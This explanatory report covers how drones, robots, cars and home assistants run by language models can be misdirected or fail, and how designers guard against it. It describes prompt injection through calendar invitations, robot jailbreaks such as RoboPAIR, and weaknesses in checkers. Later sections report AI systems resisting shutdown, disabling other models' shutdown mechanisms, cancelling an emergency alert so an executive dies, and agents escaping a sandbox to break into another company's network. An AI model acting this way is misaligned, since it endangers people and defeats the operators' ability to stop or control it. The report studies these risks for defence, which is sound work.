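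Deliberately crashing a drone in this way is called flight termination. The termination system is most dependable when it has its own radio receiver and power supply, so that it still works if the flight controller fails. In July 2019, a prototype racing aircraft, the Alauda Airspeeder, stopped responding to its controls at Goodwood in Sussex. The AAIB (2021) found that the kill switch had no effect. The aircraft climbed to about 8,000 feet, ran out of battery and fell in a field about 40 metres from occupied houses.

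Termination carries its own risk, since a false signal would bring down a working drone. It also may not end the flight at once. When a jet-powered model aircraft lost its radio link at Abingdon in 2023, its failsafe shut down the engine, but the AAIB notes that the aircraft glided on and landed on a garage roof outside the airfield.

A parachute makes the fall less dangerous. If it slowed the West Bridgford drone to 5 m/s, the impact energy would drop to 90 joules. But a parachute needs height and time to open. When a drone stalled at Aberporth in Wales in April 2026, an observer deployed its parachute by remote command, but it did not have time to inflate (AAIB, 2026).

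Keeping people at a distance is the only one of these safeguards that does not depend on equipment aboard the drone. The distance has to allow for how far the drone moves sideways as it falls. A drone that starts to fall from 116 metres while travelling at 15 m/s would land about 73 metres further on, ignoring air resistance. The organisers in Durham kept a 60-metre-wide strip clear around their display, but the stray drone landed 50 metres beyond it. Police and delivery drones often cannot keep even that far from people, because they have to fly over streets and up to homes.

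## Assistants and robots run by language models, and how outsiders misdirect them

The researchers who broke into the Jeep and the Leaf needed flaws in the cars' software. Language models give outsiders another way in, because the models take instructions in ordinary language and can't reliably distinguish their user's instructions from somebody else's. Researchers have used this weakness to open a window and switch on a boiler in a real home. The evidence for cars and robots is weaker, since much of it comes from threat models, simulators and language models' answers to written scenarios.

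### How a request becomes a movement

Suppose someone tells a phone assistant that the living room is cold. The language model makes a plan, in this case the single step of raising the temperature. It then writes a call, a short structured message that names a device, a function and a value, such as "thermostat, set temperature, 21". Ordinary software sends the call to the thermostat, whose controller turns on the heating. The thermostat receives only the call, so it would do the same if the instruction had come from a stranger's email.

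Robots work in a similar way but need more steps. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (Huang, V B and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner that breaks a request such as "clean the kitchen" into actions. A translation module turns each action into code or motor commands, and the hardware carries them out. Cameras and other sensors then report the result to the planner, which can correct its plan.

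Some newer robots use end-to-end models, called vision-language-action models, without a written plan. According to Li, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, some of these models produce a series of movements from one observation. This makes the motion smoother, but the model updates the robot's actions less often.

Assistants in cars have more limited control. *DriveSafe* (2026) lists Mercedes-Benz, BMW, Tesla, Renault, General Motors and Volkswagen among the carmakers adding or developing assistants based on language models. *Agent2Agent Threats in Safety-Critical LLM Assistants* (Stappen, Turan and colleagues, 2026) reports that such assistants can already operate the climate control, windows and lighting, and can use outside services for navigation and reservations. The paper does not list steering or brakes, which carmakers keep on a separate network.

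### Why refusing harmful text is not enough

Harmless words can lead to a dangerous movement, as with the pan of boiling oil. Barez (2026) points out in *AI robots can go rogue* that the movement itself may also look harmless. A robot tilts a kettle and pours boiling water in the same way whether the water lands in a mug or on a child's hand.

Ma, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *What Breaks Embodied AI Security*, add that actions that are safe individually can be dangerous together. A robot can safely put a tea towel on a cold hob or switch on an empty one, but doing both could start a fire. A filter that judges each command separately would approve both.

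A model's refusal may also fail to stop the robot. Huang and colleagues describe cases where a model refuses in words but still writes the harmful plan in a form the robot can execute. If the software that translates the model's output into robot actions checks only for valid commands, it will process them despite the refusal.

The need to turn words into movement also gives some protection. Many jailbreaks that work on chatbots fail on robots because the resulting plan contains logical errors or calls functions that the robot doesn't have. But innocent requests can go wrong at the same step. Huang and colleagues note that a robot may behave differently when told to "grab" a ball from a table than when told to "pick up" the ball.

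### The calendar invitation

The best evidence that a stranger could move things in someone's home comes from *Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025). The researchers attacked Google's Gemini assistants, which were then in public use, by prompt injection, hiding instructions in emails, shared documents and the titles of calendar invitations.

Gemini has a central model that passes work to helper agents, including one for the calendar and one for household devices. Google had prevented the helpers from starting one another, but the central model could start any of them, and the calendar helper sent it the text of each invitation. When the user asked about upcoming meetings, instructions hidden in an invitation reached the central model along with the list. After the user's next ordinary message, the central model used the home helper to open the windows, switch on the boiler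 or turn on the lights.

The attacker needed the victim's email address but no special equipment. The invitation also had to appear in the victim's calendar. Google lets users choose whether invitations appear there from everyone, only from known senders, or only after the user responds to the email. The stricter settings would keep out many strangers, but the "known senders" setting might still admit a former partner or a colleague.

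Nassi and colleagues described 14 threats and classified 73% of them as high to critical risks, although the ratings they list come to 10 out of 14, or 71%. Most of the 14 concern privacy, nuisance or fraud. The team rated the window threat "critical" because of the privacy risk that somebody could photograph the resident through it. On safety alone they rated it "severe", because a burglar could climb in, and they rated the boiler and lights "moderate". They used only their own accounts and devices, so the demonstrations prove that the attack was possible but don't show how often it would work in other homes.

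Nassi and colleagues reported their findings to Google in February 2025. Google then added more confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter handling of web links and software that tries to recognise injected instructions. Google said it had tested these defences extensively itself. Nassi and colleagues estimate that a good set of defences would reduce the risks to between "very low" and "medium". That estimate comes from their scoring system rather than from a new attack on the repaired assistant, and the defences they scored are not identical to Google's.

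The weakness also exists outside Google. *Risky-Bench* (2026), a test of seven AI agents, found that they relied too heavily on what their tools returned, so harmful instructions in that output could get past their safeguards. An attacker with very little access could cause some failures, and failures became much more common as that access grew.

### In-car assistants and the 27-second claim

Stappen and colleagues at BMW and the Technical University of Munich worry about assistants that talk to other companies' agents. A car's assistant might book a table by exchanging messages with a restaurant's agent through Google's Agent2Agent protocol. The protocol checks who sent a message but leaves the receiving agent to judge the content. If somebody tampered with the restaurant's agent, it would still pass the identity check, and the car's assistant might give its messages the same weight as the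 driver's words.

They suggest that the assistant could cause harm by bombarding the driver with questions at motorway speed, announcing that the engine is about to fail, or running the heating at full power until an electric car's battery is empty. An attacker could do all of this without access to the steering.

Nobody tried these scenarios on a production car. The researchers also built a tool that searches for possible attack routes, but it cannot estimate how likely an attack is because it treats every link in a route as equally easy to exploit. As evidence that the assistants are unreliable, the researchers cite the CAR-bench benchmark, in which even leading models consistently resolved ambiguous requests less than half the time.

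Stappen and colleagues also write that talking to a car can distract a driver for up to 27 seconds after the conversation ends. The figure comes from research for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, summarised in the University of Utah's *Up to 27 seconds of inattention after talking to your car* (2015). The researchers tested ten 2015 vehicles and three types of smartphone. According to the American motoring organisation AAA, drivers travelling at 25 mph (40 km/h) covered nearly three football fields in 27 seconds. Even the least distracting systems left drivers impaired for more than 15 seconds.

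The 27-second figure is the top of a range for voice systems that are now more than ten years old, and it measures attention, not crashes. A language model may distract drivers less, because they don't have to repeat misunderstood commands, or more, because it can hold a long conversation. The 2015 tests don't show which, but they suggest that a driver may not be fully attentive the moment an assistant stops talking.

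### Misleading signs

A car or drone can also read an attacker's words through its camera. Conventional driving software sorts road signs into fixed categories, so a forged speed-limit sign can mislead it about the speed limit but cannot give it a new task. A vision-language model can read whole sentences, so a sentence on a poster might work as a prompt injection.

Ma and colleagues treat changes to the surroundings as a separate class of attack, which includes rearranged objects, altered shapes and printed patterns that confuse image recognition. They point out that these attacks avoid digital defences completely and can keep working after a software update. The attacker needs no account, password or email address, only somewhere to put a sign. But a sign affects only the machines that pass it, and people can see it and take it down.

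A driving system can guard against forged signs by checking them against its map and what other vehicles are doing. It can also treat text seen by the camera as information about the scene and never as an instruction, though current language models do not reliably distinguish the two.

### Robots that approve harmful tasks

Lindahl (2025) describes tests of popular language models by researchers at King's College London, the University of Birmingham and Carnegie Mellon University. The researchers used everyday settings, such as helping in a kitchen or assisting an older person at home, and based the harmful tasks partly on FBI reports about technology-based abuse. Every model failed the tests and approved at least one command that could cause serious harm.

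The models overwhelmingly approved an instruction to take away someone's wheelchair, crutch or cane. Several also judged it acceptable or feasible for a robot to threaten office workers with a kitchen knife. Getting these responses seems to have required no clever wording. A robot would still have to be able to carry out the tasks. The researchers conclude that a language model should not be the only system controlling a physical robot.

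Barez and his colleagues tested disguised requests on a range of AI-controlled robots. The robots refused blunt commands to hurt someone, but when the researchers presented a request as fiction, a commercial robot dog picked out crowds as places to put a bomb.

In 2024, researchers automated this kind of attack with RoboPAIR, in which one language model keeps rewording a harmful request until another accepts it. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested RoboPAIR and four other methods on a simulated household robot. The harmful tasks included starting fires, causing electric shocks and poisoning people. With RoboPAIR, the robot caused the intended harm in about 50% of attempts, and the average for all five methods was 48%. The robot's planner was GPT-4o, a model from 2024, but the researchers found largely similar trends with the newer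 DeepSeek-V3.2.

### How realistic the tests were

| Study | What the researchers tested | What an attacker would need |
|---|---|---|
| Nassi and colleagues | Gemini assistants in public use, with the researchers' own household devices | The victim's email address and a calendar that accepts the invitation |
| Stappen and colleagues | No working system; they analysed possible attacks | Control of a service that exchanges messages with the car |
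| Lindahl | Language models' responses to robot scenarios | Permission to give the robot instructions |
| Barez | Several robots, including a commercial robot dog | Permission to give the robot instructions |
| Wang and colleagues | A simulated household robot | Permission to give the robot instructions |

Of these studies, only the Gemini study shows an outsider operating devices in a home. The only vendor fix described in any of them is Google's.

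The robot studies cover a different danger, jailbreaking, which requires the attacker to be able to talk to the robot. A stranger on the other side of the world usually can't, so the likely attackers are people who already have access, such as an abusive partner, a visitor or a passer-by who speaks to a robot in a hospital corridor. The person at risk may be someone else in the room. In a prompt injection, the victim is the user, who may only have asked about tomorrow's meetings.

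### Checkers between the model and the machine

A checker is a separate program that inspects a request, a plan or a command and blocks it if it looks dangerous. Wang and colleagues tested six on the same simulated robot, using 300 harmful tasks disguised in five ways and 300 harmless ones. The table gives results for four of the six, with GPT-4o as the planner.

| Checker | What it inspects | Attacks that ended in harm | Safe requests blocked |
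|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 47.7% | – |
| AgentSpec | Each action, using fixed rules | 35.6% | 3.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | The text of the request | 20.1% | 2.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | The text of the plan | 21.2% | 21.7% |
| EMBGuard | The text of the plan | 19.6% | 31.1% |
| RoboSafe | Each action, using a language model | 5.8% | 91.0% |

RoboSafe prevented the most harm, but the robot completed only 11% of its safe tasks with it, compared with 65% without a checker. If a household made 20 harmless requests a day, RoboSafe would block about 18 of them. Llama Guard, when it checked only the text of the request, would block about one every two days.

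Even at that lower rate, most alarms would be false if attacks were rare. If one request in 1,000 were malicious, Llama Guard would wrongly block about 27 of the other 999. It missed 40% of attacks in the test, so it would have a 60% chance of catching the malicious one. An owner who had seen only false alarms might well switch it off.

Giving the checkers a camera image of the room reduced false alarms but made them miss more attacks. Llama Guard missed 44% of attacks when given only the plan's text and 66% when also given the image. Wang and colleagues suggest that an ordinary-looking kitchen may make a harmful request seem safer.

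Instead of blocking a dangerous plan, a checker called RoboGuard can send it back to the planner for a new version. RoboGuard let 82% of attacks through, but only 24% ended in harm. The researchers credit the replanning, although some attacks also failed when the robot had no checker.

Checks also take time. AgentSpec's fixed rules added almost no delay, Llama Guard and EMBGuard took 0.12 to 0.60 seconds per task, and RoboSafe took almost 23 seconds. A household robot can wait half a second before it picks up a pan, but a car at 100 km/h travels about 17 metres in 0.6 seconds. Li and colleagues warn that in an emergency a delay can make a correct decision useless. A checker that examines one action at a time may also step in only after the robot has carried out part of the plan.

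All the tests took place in simulation, and the attacker always spoke to the robot directly. They therefore show little about how well the checkers would detect instructions hidden in a calendar or on a sign.

### Fixed limits on speed and force

Barez recommends a physical emergency brake and zones around people that a robot's arms cannot enter. These limits on movement don't depend on whether the model or its checker has interpreted the request correctly.

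One way to build such a zone is a control barrier function, which Feng and colleagues list among the formal methods for keeping a machine's actions within bounds. It uses the machine's current state to calculate which commands are safe. For an arm near a person, a simple version limits the approach speed to v = k(d − m), where d is the distance to the person, m is the minimum distance allowed and k is a constant. If k is 2 per second and m is 0.5 metres, the arm may approach at up to 2 m/s from 1.5 metres away and 0.2 m/s from 0.6 metres away, and it must stop at 0.5 metres. The controller applies this limit whatever speed the model requests. The method relies on accurate distance measurements, so it can't protect someone the sensors have missed.

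Other limits make a collision less harmful. ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that work beside people, sets out how much force, pressure and energy the human body can tolerate. A moving part's kinetic energy rises with the square of its speed, so a 5 kg arm has 2.5 joules at 1 m/s but only 0.16 joules at 0.25 m/s.

Such limits protect people from impacts but from little else. A robot that moves slowly and gently can still pour boiling water on someone or take away a wheelchair that its owner needs. To prevent this kind of harm, either the robot has to understand the situation or a person has to approve the action.

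### Asking the user first

Google's response to the calendar attack included asking users to confirm actions. Confirmation works well for actions that are rare and easy to understand. If people ask about their meetings and the phone prompts them to confirm opening the bedroom window, most will notice that something is wrong.

Stappen and colleagues argue that people who are busy driving may confirm requests they would otherwise question. They also describe a manipulated message that persuades the driver to give the harmful command themselves, so that a confirmation would seem to come from a willing user. Each confirmation request also takes some of the driver's attention, so a car that asked about every minor action could create the distraction it was supposed to prevent.

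If a misled assistant writes the confirmation question, it may describe the action wrongly. Ordinary software can avoid this by generating the question from the command the assistant issued, for example "Open bedroom window?"

Nassi and colleagues also suggest a countdown with a cancel button, but only as a last resort, because it relies on the user to stop the attack. They left it out of their estimate of the remaining risk. A countdown would not help someone who was asleep or had left their phone in another room.

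### Keeping the model away from the actuators

Designers can also restrict what a misled model can request. In a car, the software that receives the assistant's calls might accept cabin temperatures between 16 and 28 degrees and reject everything else.

An assistant's permissions can change during a conversation. Nassi and colleagues propose that once an assistant has read outside material, such as an email or an invitation, it should need the user's approval to start another agent. This would interrupt the calendar attack even if the model followed the hidden instructions. It would also interrupt useful requests, such as turning on the heating an hour before the last meeting ends, because the assistant has to read the calendar first.

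Users can disconnect devices that they don't need the assistant to control. A lamp is reasonable to leave connected, but for a front-door lock or a ground-floor window, the risk of a break-in outweighs the convenience. Nassi and colleagues recommend keeping permissions to a minimum but don't want safety to depend on it, since most users are not security experts.

This separation is hardest to achieve in robots that use vision-language-action models. These models output movements directly, so there may be no short list of calls to restrict and no written plan to check. A separate controller can still limit speed, force and position, but it receives only numbers for the joints, which would be the same whether the robot held a kettle over a mug or over someone's hand.

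## Whether an AI could and would act against its operator unprompted

An AI that opens someone's window because of an instruction hidden in a calendar invitation is carrying out harm that a person chose. An AI might also harm its operator without an attacker, because doing so helps it finish a task it was given. A well-known example is the story of a US Air Force drone that killed its own operator in a simulation that never took place.

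### The drone that "killed" its operator

In May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference. According to the society's summary, he described a drone that had to find and destroy anti-aircraft missile sites. A person had the final say on each strike, but the drone's training favoured destroying the sites, so when the operator refused permission, the drone attacked the operator. Air Force Times (2023) quotes Hamilton as saying, "It killed the operator because that person was keeping it from accomplishing its objective." In Hamilton's account, the trainers then deducted points for killing the operator, and the drone destroyed the communication tower that carried the operator's orders.

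On 2 June the Air Force said that it had run no such simulation and that Hamilton's remarks had probably been anecdotal. Hamilton said that he had misspoken and that the story was a thought experiment from outside the military. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023) could not establish where the story came from. Full Fact could not verify which simulations the Air Force runs, but it saw no evidence for the original version once Hamilton had withdrawn it.

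Some news sites still present the story as fact. The Belarusian broadcaster CTV.BY describes the simulation as real, says nobody was hurt, and credits The Guardian. The Guardian reported the retraction on 3 June 2023, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *US colonel causes stir over potential challenges when using generative AI*. In Mexico, TV Azteca's *Dron operado por Inteligencia Artificial mata a su operador humano* describes the simulation as a test the US armed forces carried out.

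Hamilton retracted his claim that the event had happened, but said the Air Force would not need to run the experiment to realise that this was "a plausible outcome".

### Why a fixed penalty stops working

Suppose a drone earns 10 points for each target it destroys, and its operator vetoes 3 targets in 10. The drone averages 7 points per target with the operator in charge and 10 without, so disabling the operator would gain it 3 points per target.

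The designers might notice this and deduct 5 points for disabling the operator. If there is only one target, the penalty works, because the drone would gain 3 points and lose 5. With two targets it would gain 6 and lose 5, and with twenty it would finish 55 points ahead. A one-time penalty works only if it exceeds 3 points multiplied by the number of targets the drone will ever meet, which the designers may not know.

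A penalty, however large, deters only the act it applies to. If a drone loses 1,000 points for disabling its operator but none for destroying the tower, attacking the tower raises its score even if that lets it hit only one more target. This explains why the drone attacks the tower in the second half of Hamilton's story.

The designers could instead award 10 points for every veto the drone obeys. The drone would then average 10 points per target with or without the operator, and even a small penalty would protect the operator. But the designers would have to get the numbers right, because if an obeyed veto earned 12 points, the drone would score best by proposing targets that the operator was sure to refuse.

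The story also depends on Hamilton's drone being allowed to fire when it receives no message. If the weapon stayed locked until the operator approved each target, a drone that had destroyed the tower would receive no approvals and earn no points. The operator would then add 7 points per target to the drone's score. This kind of lock, called an interlock, works as long as the drone's software can neither open it nor forge an approval.

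Software must also be able to come up with the idea of attacking its operator. An ordinary flight controller contains no representation of an operator who might get in the way. Software that learns by trial and error would have to discover the attack by chance during training, whereas a language model could work it out from the text about people it was trained on.

A civilian version need not involve violence. Suppose a delivery drone's planning software earns points for each parcel delivered, and a supervisor cancels 3 flights in 10 because of wind. If the software could delay the supervisor's messages, it would gain as much per flight as the military drone gained per target. The drone would then fly in unsafe wind and could crash onto people below.

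### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues looked for a design that gives a machine a reason to leave its off switch alone. Software that treats its objective as settled has a reason to disable the switch, because it can't achieve that objective once switched off. Stuart Russell, one of the co-authors, had put this as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The paper notes that earlier work on adjusting a robot's goals could at best make it indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off.

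In their game, the machine's objective is to do what is best for a person, but the machine is uncertain what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and let the person decide. Suppose the planned action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4.

| Machine's choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 | −2 |
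| Switch itself off | – | 0 |
| Defer to a person who judges correctly | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 | +6 |

Deferring is best because the person stops the action exactly when it would do harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to someone who always judges correctly is never worse than the other two choices, and is better whenever the machine considers both a good and a bad result possible. Unlike Hamilton's imaginary drone, for which a veto was only a loss of points, this machine treats a veto as evidence that the action would be a mistake.

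The result can fail if the machine is overconfident. Suppose its software estimates a 0.99 probability of a good result when the true figure is still 0.6. By its own estimate, acting at once is worth 9.7 points and deferring to an operator who never errs is worth 9.9. If the operator catches every bad action but wrongly stops one good action in twenty, the estimated value of deferring falls to 9.4, so the machine acts at once. The person then loses 2 points on average, when deferring to the same operator would have gained them 5.7.

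It can also fail if the person errs. With the original odds, if the person makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad, deferring is worth 6 − 14*e*. This beats switching off as long as the person is wrong less than about 43% of the time. Above that, the machine switches itself off. If the action has a 0.8 chance of being good, acting at once is worth 4 and deferring is worth 8 − 12*e*, so the machine has a reason to ignore an operator who is wrong more than a third of the time.

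An AI is sometimes right to ignore a person's commands. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, and say it would be irresponsible to offer the child an off switch. The case is harder when an adult presses "stop" after smelling smoke that the car's sensors have missed. If most passengers press "stop" for poor reasons, software that has learned this may discount the one with a good reason.

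Designers can't solve the problem by making a machine as uncertain as possible, because too much uncertainty makes it less useful, and the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. The proof also assumes that the machine can learn about the person's wishes only from their decision. If it had another source, it might disable the switch, consult that source and then decide for itself.

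Language models are not built around an explicit estimate of this kind, so researchers cannot use the theorem to predict what one would do if it controlled a car. They have had to test the models instead.

### Machines that resisted shutdown

In Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!*, a robot dog controlled by a language model acted to prevent its shutdown in 3 of 10 physical trials and 52 of 100 simulated ones. With only 10 physical trials, the true rate for the physical robot could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

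Palisade had reported similar behaviour in September 2025 from language models working on arithmetic problems on a computer. Researchers at Google DeepMind replied that ambiguous instructions explained those results better than a drive to survive. The models had instructions to finish the problems and to allow a shutdown, but it was unclear which took priority. When the DeepMind team specified that shutdown took priority, the models they tested stopped resisting it.

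A participant in a one-week project at BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, repeated the comparison with OpenAI's o4-mini. The model resisted shutdown in about 15% of 100 runs with Palisade's instructions and in none of 100 runs with the clearer ones. This supports DeepMind's explanation for one model in one setting. But zero failures in 100 runs is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3%. At that rate, a household robot whose owner switched it off daily would resist about 11 times a year.

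This explanation fits the robot dog less well, because Palisade found that in simulation, explicit instructions to allow shutdown reduced the resistance but did not eliminate it. Those instructions may still have been less clear than DeepMind's.

An AI that resists being switched off because its instructions were ambiguous is less alarming than one with a will to survive, but it may be just as dangerous to the person trying to switch it off. People also often give ambiguous instructions. Someone who tells a robot to finish the ironing by six, and then tries to stop it at half past five, has probably never said which order matters more. If ambiguity is the cause, the manufacturer can address it by adding a standing rule that a stop command overrides every task.

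Later studies disagree about how much prompting the behaviour needs. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) describes research published by Google DeepMind in March 2026, in which scheming and sabotage for self-preservation dropped to almost nothing when the instructions did not stress the importance of the goal. The researchers said that companies almost never stress a goal in this way in practice. *SchemeArena* (2026), a stress test of AI agents, identifies an explicit long-term goal as the main driver of scheming, although some scheming appeared without one.

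Kahn also reports contrary results from computer scientists at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz, who gave seven models tasks that would lead to another AI model's shutdown if done faithfully. The instructions neither asked the models to protect the other model nor stressed the goal, yet all seven sometimes protected it. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the other model's shutdown mechanism in 99.7% of trials when the two had a record of working well together. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown mechanism in 31% of trials when another model was present and in 1% when it was alone. Claude Haiku 4.5 openly refused such tasks and argued against the shutdown.

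Dawn Song, who led the research, does not know why the models behave this way. Possible explanations include role-playing and patterns in the training text. The scenarios involved a fictional company, and the team had not yet tested whether models would do the same to protect a person's job, or whether they would resist a driver or passenger.

Small changes in wording or circumstances can evidently move the rate from almost zero to almost 100%, so a reassuring test result in one setting is weak evidence about another. The safer design is a hard-wired stop button that cuts power to a robot's motors, as a lift's safety chain does, so the robot can be stopped without the model's cooperation. This design would not work for a drone in flight.

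### The executive in the server room

In 2025 Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, tested whether models would let a person die. In the scenario, an executive who intended to shut the model down was trapped in a server room with lethal heat and too little oxygen. An automatic alert called the emergency services, but the model could cancel it. According to VentureBeat, the ability to cancel alerts was intended for drills, and most of the models used it to let the executive die.

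Fortune (2025) reports that Anthropic called the set-up "extremely contrived". The software developer Simon Willison also considers it particularly contrived. The scenario supplied a motive, a victim and a convenient means of killing him, so a model might have treated it as fiction. Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* says that the company uses artificial scenarios to find problems early, and that it knew of no case of this behaviour in real use at the time.

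The legal publication Lawfare takes the result more seriously and concludes that the models appear to have "virtually no hard red lines" when their goals or continued existence are at stake. One artificial scenario cannot support so broad a conclusion, but it does show that safety training had not made every model refuse to let someone die. The test used models from 2025, and newer ones may behave better or worse.

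A situation similar to the test could arise in an ordinary lift. A person stuck in a lift depends on an emergency call, and a building owner might want AI to filter out false alarms. If the AI could cancel calls, it could cause a death without moving the lift. The owner can avoid this risk by letting the AI add information to calls, such as the floor where the lift has stopped, but not block or end them.

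### What AI agents have broken into

An agent that had a reason to act against its operator would still need access to the machine. Language models have become much better at finding software flaws that give such access, but people directed the models that found flaws in Firefox and in the servers behind two carmakers' apps.

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems without being told to. OpenAI was testing the models' hacking skills in an environment that was supposed to be closed off from the internet. The Los Angeles Times reports that the models got out, connected to the internet, and combined several software flaws with stolen credentials to carry out the intrusion. OpenAI had asked the models to hack, but had not authorised them to steal credentials or enter another company's network.

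According to early accounts, the models were looking for the answers to their test. METR, a non-profit organisation that measures AI capabilities, investigated and concluded in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored. About 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. Neither account suggests that they were trying to hurt anyone. Breaking into another company's computers looked useful for their task, which is how Bengio expects dangerous subgoals to arise.

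Some AI ethicists told the Los Angeles Times that this was a case of poor security, not a rogue AI. Timnit Gebru accused the companies of turning bad practices into marketing. Rumman Chowdhury called the security insufficient and wants independent organisations to test such systems. OpenAI was responsible for the failed containment, but the agents still attacked a target that nobody had given them. A company that connects agents to cars or lifts could also fail to contain them.

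The test was also unusual because a model in a hacking exercise is supposed to look for ways past barriers, unlike a household assistant that sets the heating. The intrusion is therefore strong evidence that agents can break into a company's network, but weaker evidence that an ordinary assistant would try. The problem is not confined to one exercise, though, as the Los Angeles Times also reports that METR has documented 44 incidents of AI agents acting against their users' intentions.

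### From networks to machines

The Hugging Face intrusion involved computer networks, not vehicles, lifts or drones. But the servers behind a car maker's app are also networked computers, so an agent that could enter Hugging Face could probably enter some of them. What it could do next would depend on the car's own safeguards.

AI agents can operate vehicles when people let them. Jacobs's *AI agents push battlefield autonomy closer to reality in military tests* describes a demonstration in California by the American start-up Scout AI. After someone entered a command, a large AI model divided the mission among smaller models aboard an off-road vehicle and several drones. The smaller models issued commands to the driving and flight systems, and one drone destroyed an unarmed truck with an explosive charge without human intervention during the attack. Scout AI had built the system to do this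 and expected it to need at least another year of development before deployment.

A Russian drone killed three people in Zaporizhzhia, but humans had sent it to attack a petrol station. Digital Trends' *Autonomous AI drones are now killing humans, and there’s no going back* reports that Ukraine has also tested fully autonomous systems against fuel stores and military equipment in Crimea.

These cases include agents that broke into a network without orders and AI that controlled machines because people had put it in charge. None involves an AI agent seizing a car, lift or drone on its own initiative.

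An AI acting against its operator might be hard to recognise. An agent that had obtained a fleet company's credentials would send valid commands from a valid account, so the car's records might look the same as if an employee had sent them. Investigators could tell the difference only if the company separately recorded which person or agent issued each command, and stored that record where the agent could not alter it.

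## How many devices can fail at once

An intruder with a fleet company's credentials could send the same command to every car on the account. An ordinary server fault can stop just as many cars. The number of people hurt depends on what the devices share, such as a server, an update or a team of remote staff, and on what each device does when that fails.

### A thousand cars and one server

Suppose a company runs 1,000 cars, and each breaks down on 1 day in 10,000. If the breakdowns are independent, meaning that one doesn't make another more likely, several cars will rarely break down on the same day.

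| Cars that break down on the same day | How often to expect it |
|---|---|
| At least 1 | Every 10 or 11 days |
| At least 2 | Every 7 months |
| At least 3 | Every 18 years |
| At least 4 | Every 700 years |

The probability of a hundred breakdowns on one day is roughly a decimal point followed by 260 zeros and a 6, so it effectively never happens.

Now suppose that none of the cars can run without a server that fails on 1 day in 1,000. All 1,000 cars will stop together in a common-cause failure about once every three years, and the chance of at least one such failure in any given year is 31%.

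Average breakdown rates may not show this difference. If the server failed on only 1 day in 10,000, it would cause as many breakdowns per car as the independent faults did, but 1,000 cars would break down at once, about every 27 years on average. A company that had operated for five years would have an 83% chance of never having had a server failure.

A backup server may also help less than its owner expects. If two servers each fail on 1 day in 1,000, independently of each other, both will fail on the same day about once in 2,700 years. But if one failure in ten comes from something they share, such as the same faulty program, both will fail together about once in 27 years. Engineers call the fraction of failures with a shared cause the beta factor. In this example, those failures account for almost all the risk of losing both servers at once.

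### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

Shortly before 9 pm, people in Wuhan began calling the police about Baidu robotaxis that had stopped in the road. More than 100 of the cars stopped that evening. Some were in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, with traffic passing on both sides, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China’s Wuhan*.

The police said that nobody was hurt, and no news report contradicts this. Reports conflict on whether there were collisions. Infobae's *China vuelve a conceder permisos para 'robotaxis' tras incidente en Wuhan* (2026) states that there were no accidents, but *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) mentions videos of robotaxis that other vehicles had hit from behind. Tech Brew's *The day the robotaxis froze* (2026) also reports some collisions. There were probably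 a few minor ones that the official account does not mention.

The doors seem to have worked, though some reports describe passengers as trapped. A traffic officer quoted in The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* said passengers could open the doors, but some were afraid to step out into heavy traffic. One woman said her car kept displaying or announcing a warning not to open the door, according to HK01's *蘿蔔快跑癱瘓？*.

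Not all passengers got help quickly. One pressed the SOS button, reached customer service within seconds and got out. Another, Lu Guanggu, called repeatedly without an answer, and a journey that should have taken 20 minutes took him nearly two hours. A fault that stops a hundred cars also leaves the passengers in all of them relying on the same helpline.

The police blamed a "system malfunction", and according to an automated message in Lu's car, the network was at fault. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that the cars had more likely lost contact with Baidu's servers than suffered a fault in their driving software. Someone in the industry suggested to Chinese media that a safety self-check had stopped the cars by design. The last two explanations could both be right, since a lost connection might trigger such a check.

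Neither Baidu nor the government had disclosed the cause as of July, according to The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026). Baidu's cars returned to some outlying districts of Wuhan in August, but the company still had not disclosed the cause in early September, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆* (2026). Outsiders therefore cannot judge whether Baidu has fixed it.

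### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

In San Francisco, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about a third of the city, and Waymo's cars began stopping at junctions where the traffic lights had gone out. Their software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. But a car sometimes sends a remote employee a request to confirm that its plan is safe, and the power cut led to so many requests that staff fell behind.

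About 70 people were available at any one time to help Waymo's whole fleet, according to CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall*. If each request took 30 seconds to answer, they could handle 140 a minute. At 100 requests a minute, few cars would wait long. At 200 a minute, the backlog would grow by 60 every minute. After ten minutes, a new request would have 600 others ahead of it and wait more than four minutes. This could happen even if none of the cars were faulty, because they all depend on the same queue.

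According to CBS News, another cause was a mobile network failure that cut cars off from the staff. Waymo's account does not mention this failure. A car without a connection cannot send a request, so the failure might explain some of the stopped cars but not the surge in requests.

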